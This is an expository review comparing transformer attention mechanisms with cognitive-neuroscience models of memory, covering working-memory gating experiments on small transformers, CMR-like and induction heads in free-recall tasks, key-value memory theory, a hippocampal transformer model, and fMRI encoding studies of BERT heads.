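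Some evidence suggests that smaller open models still have trouble with several objects. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B on multiple-choice questions about photographs. The models scored 39% to 45% on counting and 40% to 51% on spatial relations, where guessing would give 33%. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2024 results, because the wrong answers were deliberately close to the right ones and nobody checked the automatically generated questions by hand. Replacing the photograph with a plain grey image lowered the spatial scores by only 5 to 10 percentage points, so the spatial questions are a poor test of whether a model can bind what it sees.

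## A human working-memory task given to small transformers

Working memory holds the few items a person is currently using, and it has its own binding problem. Someone waiting for a train may hold a platform number and a departure time in mind. If the train is delayed, they have to replace the time and keep the platform without confusing the two. Neuroscientists have a detailed theory of how the brain does this. Researchers at Brown University used the theory to make predictions about small transformers, which they trained on a task adapted from experiments with people.

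### Memory addresses and gates in the brain

The theory comes from O'Reilly and Frank's computational model in *Making working memory work* (2006). In the model, clusters of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, called stripes, act as memory addresses. One stripe could hold the platform while another holds the time. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as gates that control access to the stripes. Researchers call this frontostriatal gating, after the frontal cortex and the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that opens the gates.

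An input gate controls whether a new item enters memory and which stripe receives it. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* (Trutti, Sjoerds and colleagues, 2025) describes how the gate is thought to open. Activity in the striatum inhibits a nucleus that normally inhibits the thalamus, and the thalamus can then change what the prefrontal cortex is holding. A closed gate protects the old item from distractions.

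An output gate controls which stored item influences the next decision. Chatham, Frank and Badre (2014), in *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory*, point out that this would be useful because not everything in memory is relevant at the same time. The model learns when to use its gates through dopamine signals, which strengthen the gating actions that led to success.

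Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, designed reference-back-2, a human working-memory task that requires both gates. Each trial shows a letter (X or O) or a symbol (% or #) in a coloured frame. The participant says whether it matches the item in memory from the same category. One frame colour means the new item should then replace the old one, and the other means the old item should stay.

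The 30 participants in the analysis responded more slowly when the frame colour, the category or the correct response changed from one trial to the next. This fits the theory, which predicts a delay whenever a gate has to switch. Electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) also showed a different signal for each kind of switch. But Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank acknowledge that EEG cannot show whether the basal ganglia are involved.

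Brain scans have given conflicting answers to that question. Nir-Cohen and colleagues found activity in the striatum both when the gate opened and when people replaced an item. Trutti and colleagues, who used a stronger scanner and a simpler task with only one item to remember, found it only when people replaced an item. For gate opening, their data were about five times more likely if the striatum was inactive than if it was active. So a transformer could match the theory closely without matching the brain.

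### The task in text form

In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) turned the human task into text. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) added most of the control experiments in a revised paper with the same title.

The text version has two registers, or named places in memory, and each register holds one symbol. Every step gives an instruction, a register and a symbol. The model has to say whether the symbol is the same as the one in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. Suppose that register 0 holds A and register 1 holds B:

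| Step | Instruction | Register | Symbol | Right answer | Registers 0 and 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store | 0 | C | different | C, B |
| 2 | ignore | 1 | D | different | C, B |
| 3 | store | 1 | D | different | C, D |
| 4 | ignore | 0 | D | different | C, D |
| 5 | ignore | 0 | C | same | C, D |

Step 3 tests input gating. D has just appeared with register 1, but the instruction was to ignore it, so the register still holds B. Step 4 tests output gating, because D is in memory but in the wrong register.

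Traylor and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes over 100,000 sequences of ten steps each. Always answering "different" would be right 66% of the time. The best shortcut they tried was to answer "same" whenever the symbol had been stored in that register at any earlier point. This was right 80% of the time, but it fails when another symbol has since replaced the symbol in question.

### Keys as input gates, queries as output gates

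The transformers had two layers with two heads each and no feedforward blocks. Traylor and colleagues chose one that answered every test question correctly and worked out how it did so. Like the induction mechanism, this transformer uses one layer to combine information and the next to look it up.

1. In the first layer, the heads gather the parts of each step at the position of its symbol. The vector at C in step 1 then contains "store, register 0, C". About 86% of the attention in this layer stays within the step.
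2. In the second layer, the position of the current symbol forms a query for its register. The query matches the keys of earlier steps that stored something in that register. About 70% of the attention goes to the step that stored the register's current symbol.

Stored symbols received 86.8% of the attention in the second layer, and ignored symbols received 0.4%, although the instructions to store and to ignore were equally common. Steps that used the same register as the current step received 92.5%, and steps that used the other register received 3.3%.

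To test what caused this pattern, the researchers used path patching. They changed one word in a sequence and inserted the first-layer heads' new output into either the keys or the queries of the second layer.

| Word changed | Inserted into | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| "store" to "ignore", for the symbol now in the register | keys | moves away from that symbol |
| register of that symbol | keys | moves to an earlier symbol stored in the right register |
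| register of a symbol already replaced | keys | none |
| register of the current step | query | moves to the symbol in the other register |

The model's answer followed the altered sequence in every test case. Changing the query never made the model attend to an ignored symbol. Traylor and colleagues concluded that the keys act as input gates and the queries as output gates, because the keys determine whether later steps can find a symbol and under which register, while the queries determine which of the available symbols the model reads.

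The patching shows that the instruction affects the keys. The model could have solved the task in other ways, for example by attending to ignored symbols as much as to stored ones but giving the ignored ones value vectors that had no effect on the answer.

This account does not explain how a new symbol replaces an old one. In the brain model, a stripe loses its old item when a new one enters. A transformer cannot change an earlier position, so after step 1 the key for A still encodes "store, register 0". The heads must give more weight to the more recent of the two symbols when they read. Updating, which the theory assigns to the input gate, therefore happens partly at retrieval.

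It also does not explain how the model compares the two symbols. Suppose that attention depended only on instructions, registers and positions. Without feedforward blocks, the score for "same" would then be a sum of separate contributions from the current symbol and the stored one. For two symbols A and B, this would mean

$$s(A,A)+s(B,B)=s(A,B)+s(B,A)$$

where $s$ is the score for "same". The model could not give both matching pairs a higher score than both mismatched pairs, so some of its attention weights must depend on the symbols.

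Traylor and colleagues found that patching the current symbol into the query did not change the attention. But they replaced only the first-layer heads' output, and the symbol's own vector also reaches the query directly through the residual stream. The attention may therefore depend partly on whether a symbol matches the current one, in which case the second layer does some of the comparing as well as the gating.

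### When gating does not appear

Because every transformer has keys and queries, any trained transformer might appear to have gates. Soni and colleagues tested this with two easier versions of the task, in which each register had its own set of symbols. In one version, the ignored symbols came from those sets, so the model still had to use the instruction. In the other, the ignored symbols had their own set, so the model could learn never to store them.

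The researchers measured input gating as the share of test cases in which patching the instruction into the keys changed the answer as predicted. They measured output gating the same way, but patched the register into the query. They also tested the models on pairings of symbols and registers not seen in training. For the full task, they created these by keeping 5% or 60% of the symbols out of one of the two registers during training.

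| Training task | Input gating | Output gating | Accuracy, familiar pairings | Accuracy, new pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task, 5% of symbols held out | learned | learned | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Full task, 60% held out | learned | learned | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Own symbols, ignored ones from the same sets | learned | not learned | 94.6% | 77.2% |
| Own symbols, ignored ones from a separate set | not learned | not learned | 80.8% | 88.6% |

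The transformers learned both kinds of gating only on the full task, where any symbol could go in any register. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it reproduces a pattern from the brain models. O'Reilly and Frank had found that networks with gates had a clear advantage over other recurrent networks on the full task, but that most of this advantage disappeared in the easier versions.

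However, the controls show only that the model does not learn to use the register and instruction words unless it has to. It may still have other ways to select what it reads from memory. If each register has its own symbols, the model can use the symbol itself to find the right item. Changing the register word would then have little effect, even if the model still read selectively. The same is true of the instruction word when the ignored symbols come from a separate set.

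The models with 5% held out had seen 49 symbols per register, compared with 25 in one of the control tasks, so Soni and colleagues also ran a version with 60% held out. That lowered the number to 35, and accuracy on new pairings was still 95.3%. But 40% of the symbols still appeared in both registers, which could have taught these models, unlike the controls, that symbols can move between registers. One control group also did better on new pairings than on familiar ones. Soni and colleagues suspect its models had memorised a strategy that failed when anything unfamiliar appeared in a sequence, but did not investigate further.

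The human experiment was more like one of the control tasks than the full task. Letters belonged to one category and symbols to the other, so the item itself showed which memory to use, and ignored items came from the same categories. Transformers trained under these conditions learned input gating but not output gating. The results therefore do not show that the task people performed would teach a transformer both gates. The researchers also did not compare the models' errors with people's errors.

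Training on the full task did not guarantee gating either. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more models that differed only in their random starting weights. Five answered every test question correctly, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five perfect models reached 100% on both gating measures less than halfway through training. Many of the other models scored poorly on these measures, some as low as 49%. A model can therefore answer at least 94% of the questions correctly without gating, while the best known shortcut reaches only 80%. Nobody has worked out what those models do instead.

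In many of the models, the training error dropped suddenly just as the gating scores rose. The researchers compare this to people suddenly discovering the rule that makes a task easier. But transformers often improve suddenly on other tasks too, so this is weak evidence that the models learn like people.

### A third register

The theory also predicts that part of the difficulty of remembering several things comes from learning to manage them rather than from a lack of space. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2024) reports that a network that had few stripes but could combine items outperformed a network with a stripe for every item. With more stripes, the network had more trouble learning which gating actions had led to success.

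Soni and colleagues tested this by adding a third register. A transformer can attend to every earlier step, so every symbol stays available to it. Accuracy still levelled off at 95.4%, and doubling the training time made no real difference. The drop is small, since some two-register models had also scored in that range.

Models first trained on two registers scored above 95% with three registers within a few passes through the data. Models trained from scratch were still below 95% at the end of training, according to the figure's caption. The figure averages 22 runs per condition. Both groups used the same kind of network, so the network was large enough for a better solution, but training from scratch rarely found it.

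Pretraining on an easier version, in which each register had its own symbols, helped much less, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit. But those models had learned that a symbol identifies its register, which is false in the new task. Some of the difference may come from having to unlearn this.

The models generally scored lower on input gating than on output gating, whereas Soni and colleagues mention evidence that people find output gating harder to learn.

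### What corresponds to a stripe

The two versions of the paper differ on which part of a transformer resembles a stripe. Traylor and colleagues compared stripes to key vectors. In the main text of the revision, Soni and colleagues say that attention heads are "arguably functionally analogous" to stripes, although the appendix still compares stripes to keys.

If each head worked like a stripe, one of the two heads in the second layer might handle register 0 and the other register 1, which would be a clear case of separate heads carrying separate streams. Neither version shows that the model works this way, because the researchers always patched both heads of a layer together and reported their combined attention. They could test the idea by removing one second-layer head and checking whether the model made errors on only one register.

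The experiment with three registers makes the idea less likely. The pretrained models presumably had two heads per layer, like the models they continued from. If so, at least one head in the second layer must have handled more than one register, unless the models did not use one of the registers, which would be hard to reconcile with their accuracy.

Keys are also an imperfect match for stripes, because a stripe is a fixed group of neurons that holds one item after another, while a transformer computes a new key for every position. The part of the key that marks the register stays the same from one symbol to the next, much like the binding tags in pretrained language models. The closest counterpart to a stripe is therefore probably a direction in the space of keys, which both heads may be able to use.

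### Whether attention contains a gate

In *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), the independent researcher Jaeho Seol argues that self-attention has "no separable equivalent" of the brain's gate. Attention ranks items in the same operation that retrieves them, whereas the basal ganglia form a separate circuit that can allow or block access to memory, and rewards can change how that circuit behaves. Seol bases this argument on the design of transformers and on brain research, and does not test it in a trained model.

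Soni and colleagues had addressed a similar concern three months earlier, that keys and queries always work together. They replied that input and output gating are "jointly necessary yet functionally dissociable" in both the brain and a transformer. An item must be stored before it can be recalled, but storing and recalling can still be different operations. In their experiments, changing only the keys made a symbol unavailable, and changing only the query made the model read a different symbol.

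Some of this separation exists in any transformer, since every head computes its keys and queries separately. Training determines what they contain, such as the instruction and the register. Soni and colleagues add that the two functions are distinct even within a single head, but they changed both heads at once, so one head may respond more to the instruction and the other more to the register.

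A simplified formula shows how one operation can include something like a gate. Leaving out scaling and the preference for recent symbols, suppose that the score between the current step $i$ and an earlier step $j$ has two parts:

$$q_i\cdot k_j=m_{ij}+g_j$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is high if the two steps have the same register, and $g_j$ is low if step $j$ was ignored. The softmax turns this sum into a product:

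$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{g_j}\,e^{m_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{g_l}\,e^{m_{il}}}$$

In the earlier example, step 5 asks about register 0. Let $m$ be 4 for the same register and 0 for the other, and let $g$ be 0 for stored symbols and −4 for ignored ones. The attention to the four previous steps is then:

| Step | Instruction and register | $m$ | $g$ | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.96 |
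| 2 | ignore, 1 | 0 | −4 | 0.00 |
| 3 | store, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | ignore, 0 | 4 | −4 | 0.02 |

An ignored symbol gets about 1/55 as much attention as a stored one from the same register, whichever register the model is asked about. In this sense, the factor $e^{g_j}$ works like an input gate.

However, this gate works only if the query responds to the mark for "ignore". Otherwise, the query would find ignored symbols as easily as stored ones. This supports Seol's point about the architecture, because the transformer has no separate component that can keep an item out of memory. It does not contradict the patching results, which show that one trained model did control access to its earlier inputs. That control counts as a gate if the word refers to a function, but not if it refers to a separate circuit that performs the function.

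The comparison is weakest for storage. A full sequence is only 40 tokens long, and the model has access to all earlier tokens at every step. Soni and colleagues consider this useful because any difficulty must come from managing the items rather than remembering them. Seol sees it as a reason not to call the context working memory, since text just accumulates there. He cites recordings from monkeys in which neurons in the prefrontal cortex remained active after a stimulus had disappeared, keeping its location available. The transformers never had to keep anything active in this way, so the experiments can test how a system selects from memory but not how it retains what it has selected.

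## Attention heads and human free recall

The register task tests how a system updates a few items over a short sequence. Episodic memory, or memory for particular events, holds far more items, and much of the difficulty is retrieving the right one. Psychologists often study it with free recall, in which people see a list of words one at a time and then name as many as they can in any order.

After recalling one word from a list, people tend to recall another that appeared near it (temporal contiguity), and more often a later word than an earlier one (forward asymmetry). They also remember the beginning and end of the list better than the middle (primacy and recency).

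Researchers plot the first two tendencies as a curve over the lag, which is the distance in the list from the word just recalled to the next word recalled. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical human order of preference as +1, −1, +2, −2 and so on. When a word repeats, an induction head attends to the token at lag +1, so its behaviour looks like an extreme version of this curve.

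### A context that drifts

The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), which Polyn, Norman and Kahana published in 2009, explains contiguity and forward asymmetry with a context vector that changes a little with every word:

$$t_i=\rho\,t_{i-1}+\beta\,t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, and $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what the word adds to it, which during study is the word's own vector. $\beta$ sets how fast the context drifts, and $\rho$ keeps the context vector's length at one. For each word, CMR stores a link from the word to the context just before it appeared, and another from that context back to the word.

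Suppose the list is "coin, map, ring, pen, lamp", $\beta$ is 0.6, $\rho$ is 0.8, and someone has just recalled "ring". The next step works as follows.

1. "Ring" brings back the context from just before it appeared, which consists of 0.6 of "map", 0.48 of "coin" and 0.64 of whatever came before the list.
2. CMR mixes this old context with the vector for "ring" itself. A parameter, $\gamma$, sets the share of old context, which is 80% in this example.
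3. The mixture enters the current context through the equation above.
4. CMR compares the result with the context stored for each word. The better the match, the more likely the word is to come next.

The table shows the matches for the mixture alone, leaving out the rest of the current context.

| | coin | map | ring | pen | lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag from "ring" | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
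| Match with the old context | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Match with "ring" itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mixture (80% and 20%) | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The old context matches words on both sides of "ring" equally well, which produces contiguity. "Ring" entered the context only after it appeared, so its own vector matches only later words, which produces forward asymmetry. If we exclude "ring", which the person has just said, the mixture of the old context and this vector gives the typical human order of +1, −1, +2, −2.

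### From the memory model to a pair of heads

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two links in CMR can be written as two attention heads. It used a version of the induction mechanism in which the first head changes the second head's query, whereas a previous-token head changes its keys. The table compares the two systems on "Harry Potter smiled. Then Harry".

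| Step | Attention heads | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| Find the earlier occurrence | a duplicate token head attends from the second "Harry" to the first | the recalled word activates its link to a context |
| Bring back its place | the head copies the position of the first "Harry" | the link returns the context from just before the word |
| Move forward | the second head's query and key matrices turn this position into the next one | adding the word's own vector makes the context more like the one just after the word |
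| Retrieve | the second head attends to that position and copies "Potter" | the context activates its link to the next word |

Each lookup is also algebraically similar to an attention head. If $f_i$ is the vector for word $i$, the first link returns $\sum_i (f_i\cdot f_k)\,t_{i-1}$ when someone recalls word $k$. This sum has the form of an attention head without the softmax, as does retrieval from Smolensky's tensor product.

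CMR computes the context for each word from the previous context, whereas a transformer has all its position codes from the start. The mapping applies to an idealised pair of heads. Ji-An and colleagues' evidence from pretrained models concerns where heads attend, and does not show that the heads find the next word in this way. They say it is unclear whether CMR can describe the mechanism in larger transformers.

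### Scoring heads for resemblance

To measure this, Ji-An and colleagues gave each model 100 common words in random order, followed by the same words in the same order. For every head, they averaged the attention scores from each word in the second copy to the words around its first occurrence, from lag −5 to lag +5. They then searched for the CMR settings whose recall curve came closest to these 11 numbers. The remaining error, which they call the CMR distance, is

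$$d=\min_{q}\frac{1}{11}\sum_{\text{lag}}\frac{(q_{\text{lag}}-a_{\text{lag}})^2}{\text{Var}(a)}$$

where $a$ is the head's curve and $q$ is a curve that CMR can produce. They counted a head as CMR-like if its distance was below 0.5. In GPT-2 small, the distances formed one cluster near 0.1 and a looser one around 2.4.

CMR-like heads appeared in all 12 models tested: GPT-2 small, eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They were most common in the middle and late layers. In Pythia, the fitted drift rates rose early in training, when the models were improving fastest, and ended in a range similar to that found in people.

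CMR has four adjustable parameters in this procedure, which is a lot for a curve of 11 points. It can also produce very different curves. With $\beta$ at 1 and no old context, it recalls the list strictly in order. With a lot of old context, the best match is the word itself, as in the table for "ring". This may be why CMR also fits a duplicate token head that peaks at lag 0. A good fit therefore does not mean that a head's curve looks like a typical person's.

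Ji-An and colleagues compared CMR with a bell curve that also had four adjustable numbers. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average distance was 0.11 for CMR and 1.0 for the bell curve, and larger sets gave similar results. But if the variance in the formula is taken across lags, a flat line would also score about 1. The bell curve's failure to beat a flat line would be odd, because a narrow bell curve centred on +1 could reproduce the sharp peak of an ideal induction head almost exactly. The search may have missed the best bell curves, so this control is weaker than it looks.

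In the ablation experiment, Ji-An and colleagues removed the 10% of heads with the lowest CMR distance and tested the models on ordinary web text. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, since a model that uses its context well should improve as the context grows. In most models, removing these heads reduced this improvement more than removing the same number of random heads did. The effect was clearest in models that used context well to begin with, such as GPT-2 and Qwen-7B.

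This shows that the CMR-like heads matter, but many of them are also induction heads, which earlier work had already linked to the use of context. A sharper test would compare induction heads that fit CMR well with equally strong ones that fit it poorly. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some other property of these heads could explain the effect, and that other heads may compensate for those removed.

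### Removing induction heads

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues at Indiana University (2025) tested the outputs of models as well as their attention in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*. They trained models with the GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium designs from scratch, gave each model 500 words in random order, repeated a word from the middle, and recorded the probability of every other word in the list as the next token.

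After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the word at lag +1 rose roughly tenfold. This preference disappeared when Mistry and colleagues removed the roughly 5% of heads with the highest induction scores. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in models trained on the larger datasets. This is good evidence that induction heads cause the tendency to continue a list in order, but weaker evidence of a similarity to human memory, because induction heads by definition continue sequences in order.

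The attention curves of individual heads had some features of human recall, including primacy, recency and contiguity. In the induction heads, however, attention tapered off only towards later words, and the decline was steep. Mistry and colleagues fitted it with an exponential curve, $ae^{-t/\tau}$, where $t$ is the lag, and found that $\tau$ was mostly between 2 and 4 tokens, whereas human contiguity extends over a wide range of timescales. The primacy effect may come from idle heads that attend to the start of a text by default.

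In another experiment, Mistry and colleagues multiplied the position vectors of GPT-2 small by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 throughout training. Increasing the multiplier from 0.5 to 2 raised the average score of the induction heads from 0.0006 to 0.0055, but the number of these heads fell from 25 to 13. Stronger position vectors also increased the similarity between nearby positions. This fits the idea that position acts as CMR's drifting context, but it does not show that heads retrieve a context and use it as a cue.

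### Larger models

Bajaj and Mistry (2026) extended the test to four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma all had a sharp peak at lag +1, with almost no preference for other nearby words. Llama's curve was almost flat, and the base version of Mistral peaked at lag 0, meaning it tended to repeat the word it had just read. Bajaj and Mistry conclude that the sharp peak is specific to transformers rather than a copy of human memory.

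The table shows the probability that the instruction-tuned models assign to the word at lag +1. If a model spread its probability evenly over the 500 words, each would get 0.2%.

| Model | 1 induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.35% | 0.16% | 1.4% |
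| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

The random heads all came from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores. Removing them usually strengthened the preference for lag +1, so some of them may normally work against it. The induction heads were spread across the network, and removing them only from the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number across all layers. The tendency to continue in order therefore depends on the balance among many heads rather than on a stream carried by one head.

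Llama can recall a list despite its flat curve. Bajaj and colleagues also gave models examples of 14-letter lists followed by exact copies, then a new list to copy. After a correct letter, the instruction-tuned Llama chose the next letter in the list with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, compared with 0.90 for 50 random heads. Removing 100 induction heads lowered it to 0.12, compared with 0.21 for 100 random heads, so the damage was no longer specific to induction heads.

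The difference between Llama's two results is a problem for comparisons with people. Participants in free recall know they have to recall the list, but a model that reads 500 random words and a repeat is not told to recall anything. Ji-An and colleagues found CMR-like heads in Llama3-8B, a close relative of this model, so having such heads does not guarantee a human-like curve in the output.

The softmax helps explain why a head's curve can look human when the output does not. Ji-An and colleagues fitted the scores before the softmax, which turns differences between scores into ratios between attention weights. If the scores at lags +1, +2 and −1 are 6, 3 and 2, they form a fairly gentle slope, but after the softmax lag +2 gets only about 5% as much attention as lag +1, and lag −1 about 2%. Ji-An and colleagues note that attention scores differ in scale from human recall. One of the possible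 reasons they suggest is that human memory serves several goals, not just predicting the next word.

Later research extends this comparison to longer texts and other model designs. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the Indiana group, also covers state-space models, which update a running summary as each token arrives and so have something closer to CMR's context. It concludes that biases towards particular times in a text help language models distinguish episodes with similar content. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares language models with new human data on memory for the order of events in long texts, and reports that restoring the earlier context is central to the models' success.

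### What the statistics of text could explain

Words that often occur together could produce contiguity without anything like memory. If "blue" and "sky" were neighbours in the list, a model might predict "sky" after "blue" because of what it learned in training. All the experiments control for this well by putting the words in random order. Bajaj and colleagues also averaged over 5,000 different orders, which left the probabilities nearly flat at most lags.

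Random lists do not control for more general habits learned from text. When a word recurs in ordinary writing, the word that followed it last time is likely to follow again, and other words from the same passage are likely to reappear. Attending to the words near the earlier occurrence, especially those just after it, would therefore help a network predict text. That alone could produce contiguity with a forward bias. Researchers could test this by training models on text in which repeated words have different neighbours each time and checking whether the curve disappears, but none of these experiments did so.

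Ji-An and colleagues cite noisy memory as an explanation for the curve in people. If people store or retrieve some words badly, a context that also points to other nearby words lets them continue when they can't recall the next one. This explanation does not easily apply to a transformer, which has exact access to the vectors of all earlier tokens. The two systems may therefore produce similar curves while solving different problems.

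### Keys and values in human memory

That exact access is also the most obvious difference from people, who forget, and none of the experiments on recall-like heads removes it. The difference may be smaller than it seems if forgetting is mostly a failure to find memories that still exist, as Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) argue in *Key-value memory in the brain*. They propose that the brain, like an attention head, uses one code to find a memory (the key) and another for its content (the value).

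Using one code both to find a memory and to represent its content requires a compromise. Two visits to the same café have similar content, but a person needs distinct keys to recall one visit without the other. Gershman and colleagues illustrated this with a small simulation that learned a key and a value for each event. When events fell into two classes, the keys of the two classes moved to opposite corners of the space, where they were easy to tell apart, while the values moved towards the features each class was meant to return.

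CMR fits this description too, with the context as the key and the word as the value. Gershman and colleagues note that if keys change slowly over time, events that happen close together get similar keys, and that this explains many findings about human and animal memory.

They support the theory with three kinds of evidence.

- **Forgetting as failed retrieval.** Richard Shiffrin gave people a series of lists and asked them to recall the one before the latest. Their performance depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not on the length of the one that came after it. In an experiment by Berens and colleagues, people remembered fewer word locations after a delay, but those they did remember were just as precise.
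- **Keys in the hippocampus and values in the neocortex.** Winocur and colleagues trained rats to expect a shock in one place. A day later, the rats froze only there, but after a week they also froze somewhere else. A brief return to the first place restored the distinction, except in rats with damage to the hippocampus.
- **Keys that people cannot report.** People can often tell that they know an answer before they can produce it. A match between the question and a key could give them this feeling without the value.

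Some apparently lost memories survive, but the evidence on forgetting cannot show that all of them do. Even if they all did, a transformer's context would differ from human memory, because the model can compare a query with every earlier token at once and without noise. *Temporal Context Reinstatement* acknowledges this difference, describing human retrieval as "inherently lossy".

The key-value theory is also too general to show that the brain resembles attention heads in particular. Gershman and colleagues point out that many older models of memory have the same form, and that even an ordinary linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a key-value memory. The theory's more specific claim is that the brain stores keys and values in different regions, whereas a transformer computes a token's key and value from the same vector.

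### A transformer as a model of the hippocampus

The closest mathematical link to the hippocampus comes from Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*. They started from the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex that learns to predict what an animal will see as it moves around. For example, if an animal sees a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, the model should predict that going west leads back to the cat, even if the animal has never taken that last step.

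The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine stores each experience by multiplying a vector for the location by a vector for what is there, much like Smolensky's tensor product. To retrieve a memory, the model computes its new location and uses that as the cue. Whittington and colleagues showed that a single step of this retrieval reduces to attention without the softmax if two extra weighting terms stay constant. They then modified a transformer in three ways to match the model.

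1. Queries and keys are identical and depend only on position, while values depend only on what the animal sees.
2. The query comes from the present position, and the keys and values come only from earlier steps. Language models already have a similar restriction.
3. The model computes each position code from the previous one and the animal's latest movement, $e_{t+1}=\sigma(e_tW_a)$, where $W_a$ is a learned matrix for the movement $a$ and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. An ordinary transformer gives its positions codes that do not depend on movement.

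After training, some position codes resembled grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations. The units that held the attention weights resembled place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations.

These resemblances depend on the changes, particularly the third. Gershman and colleagues observe that fixed position codes would not have produced the resemblances. Recurrent networks without attention can also develop grid-like cells when they learn to navigate, so these cells are not evidence of attention. The first change also makes the model less like a language model, because a head whose keys contain only positions cannot search for an earlier occurrence of a word. Both versions of the induction mechanism need that step, at the start or the end of their search.

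The place-like units also differ from real place cells. They moved to random locations in each new environment, whereas real place cells tend to move to locations that fit the firing of particular grid cells. Whittington and colleagues suggested that another group of hippocampal cells could explain the difference, but did not test this idea against recordings.

Whittington and colleagues claim that a modified transformer is mathematically close to an existing model of the hippocampus, so its relevance to the brain depends on how good that model is. They do not argue that the brain resembles a transformer on the grounds that both develop similar cells. They also point out that people with severe damage to the hippocampus can still speak and understand language, so if the brain uses something like attention for language, it must do so elsewhere.

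## Attention heads and activity in the human cortex

If the brain uses something like attention to understand language, the language areas of the cortex are the obvious place to look for it. Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) asked whether the division of labour among a model's attention heads resembles that among these areas, in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*.

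### Predicting brain scans from attention heads

Kumar and colleagues used functional MRI (fMRI) scans of 63 people who listened to about 13 minutes of spoken stories. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds. The scanner recorded an image every 1.5 seconds, during which the storytellers spoke an average of 3.75 words. They divided the cortex into 1,000 parcels and concentrated on those in ten regions, from the early auditory cortex to areas involved in following a narrative.

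They gave BERT the same words, along with the previous 30 seconds of the story. From each of its 144 heads they took what they call a transformation, which is the weighted sum of the value vectors before the output matrix:

$$z_i^h=\sum_j A_{ij}^h W_V^h x_j$$

A transformation has 64 numbers and contains only the information one head has taken from the words it attends to. The embeddings used in earlier brain studies are the contents of the residual stream after each layer, so they combine the word itself with everything the model has added to it.

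An encoding model then predicts the activity of a parcel at scan $t$:

$$\hat y_t=\sum_{l=1}^{4}\sum_h w_{h,l}\cdot z^h_{t-l}$$

Here $z^h_{t-l}$ is the head's average transformation for the words spoken $l$ scans earlier, and $w_{h,l}$ are the fitted coefficients. The four delays allow for the slow blood response. Kumar and colleagues fitted the coefficients separately for each parcel and person on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. They also included the rates of words and speech sounds during fitting, but left them out of the predictions so that these rates would not inflate the score.

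The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, divided by a noise ceiling. The ceiling is the correlation between one listener's activity and the average activity of everyone who heard the same story. For example, a correlation of 0.1 with a ceiling of 0.4 gives a score of 25%.

### Transformations, embeddings and grammar

The transformations of all the heads together predicted brain activity about as well as the embeddings did. Both did significantly better than labels for parts of speech and grammatical relations in nine of the ten regions, all except the middle frontal gyrus. None of these features predicted activity in the early visual cortex, which is a useful check because the participants were only listening.

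In most regions, embeddings from later layers tended to predict activity better, which Kumar and colleagues took to mean that the layers do not map cleanly onto stages of processing in the cortex. The layer that best predicted a parcel's activity averaged 8.9 for embeddings and 7.2 for transformations. The transformations' scores also changed about twice as much between neighbouring layers as the embeddings' did. This makes sense, since a late embedding still contains much of what earlier layers added, while a transformation contains only what one layer gathers.

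### Single heads and cortical regions

To compare heads, Kumar and colleagues measured the size of the encoding model's coefficients for each head in each parcel. This gave every parcel a profile of 144 numbers, one per head. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the differences between profiles. Two patterns accounted for 92% of the variance and nine for 95%.

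The clearest gradient was in how far back in the text a head attends. This distance correlated at 0.65 with a head's place in the second pattern. Heads that attended further back had more weight in prefrontal areas and the left anterior temporal lobe, while heads that attended to recent words had more weight in posterior temporal areas. In GPT-2, the distance correlated at 0.77 with the main pattern.

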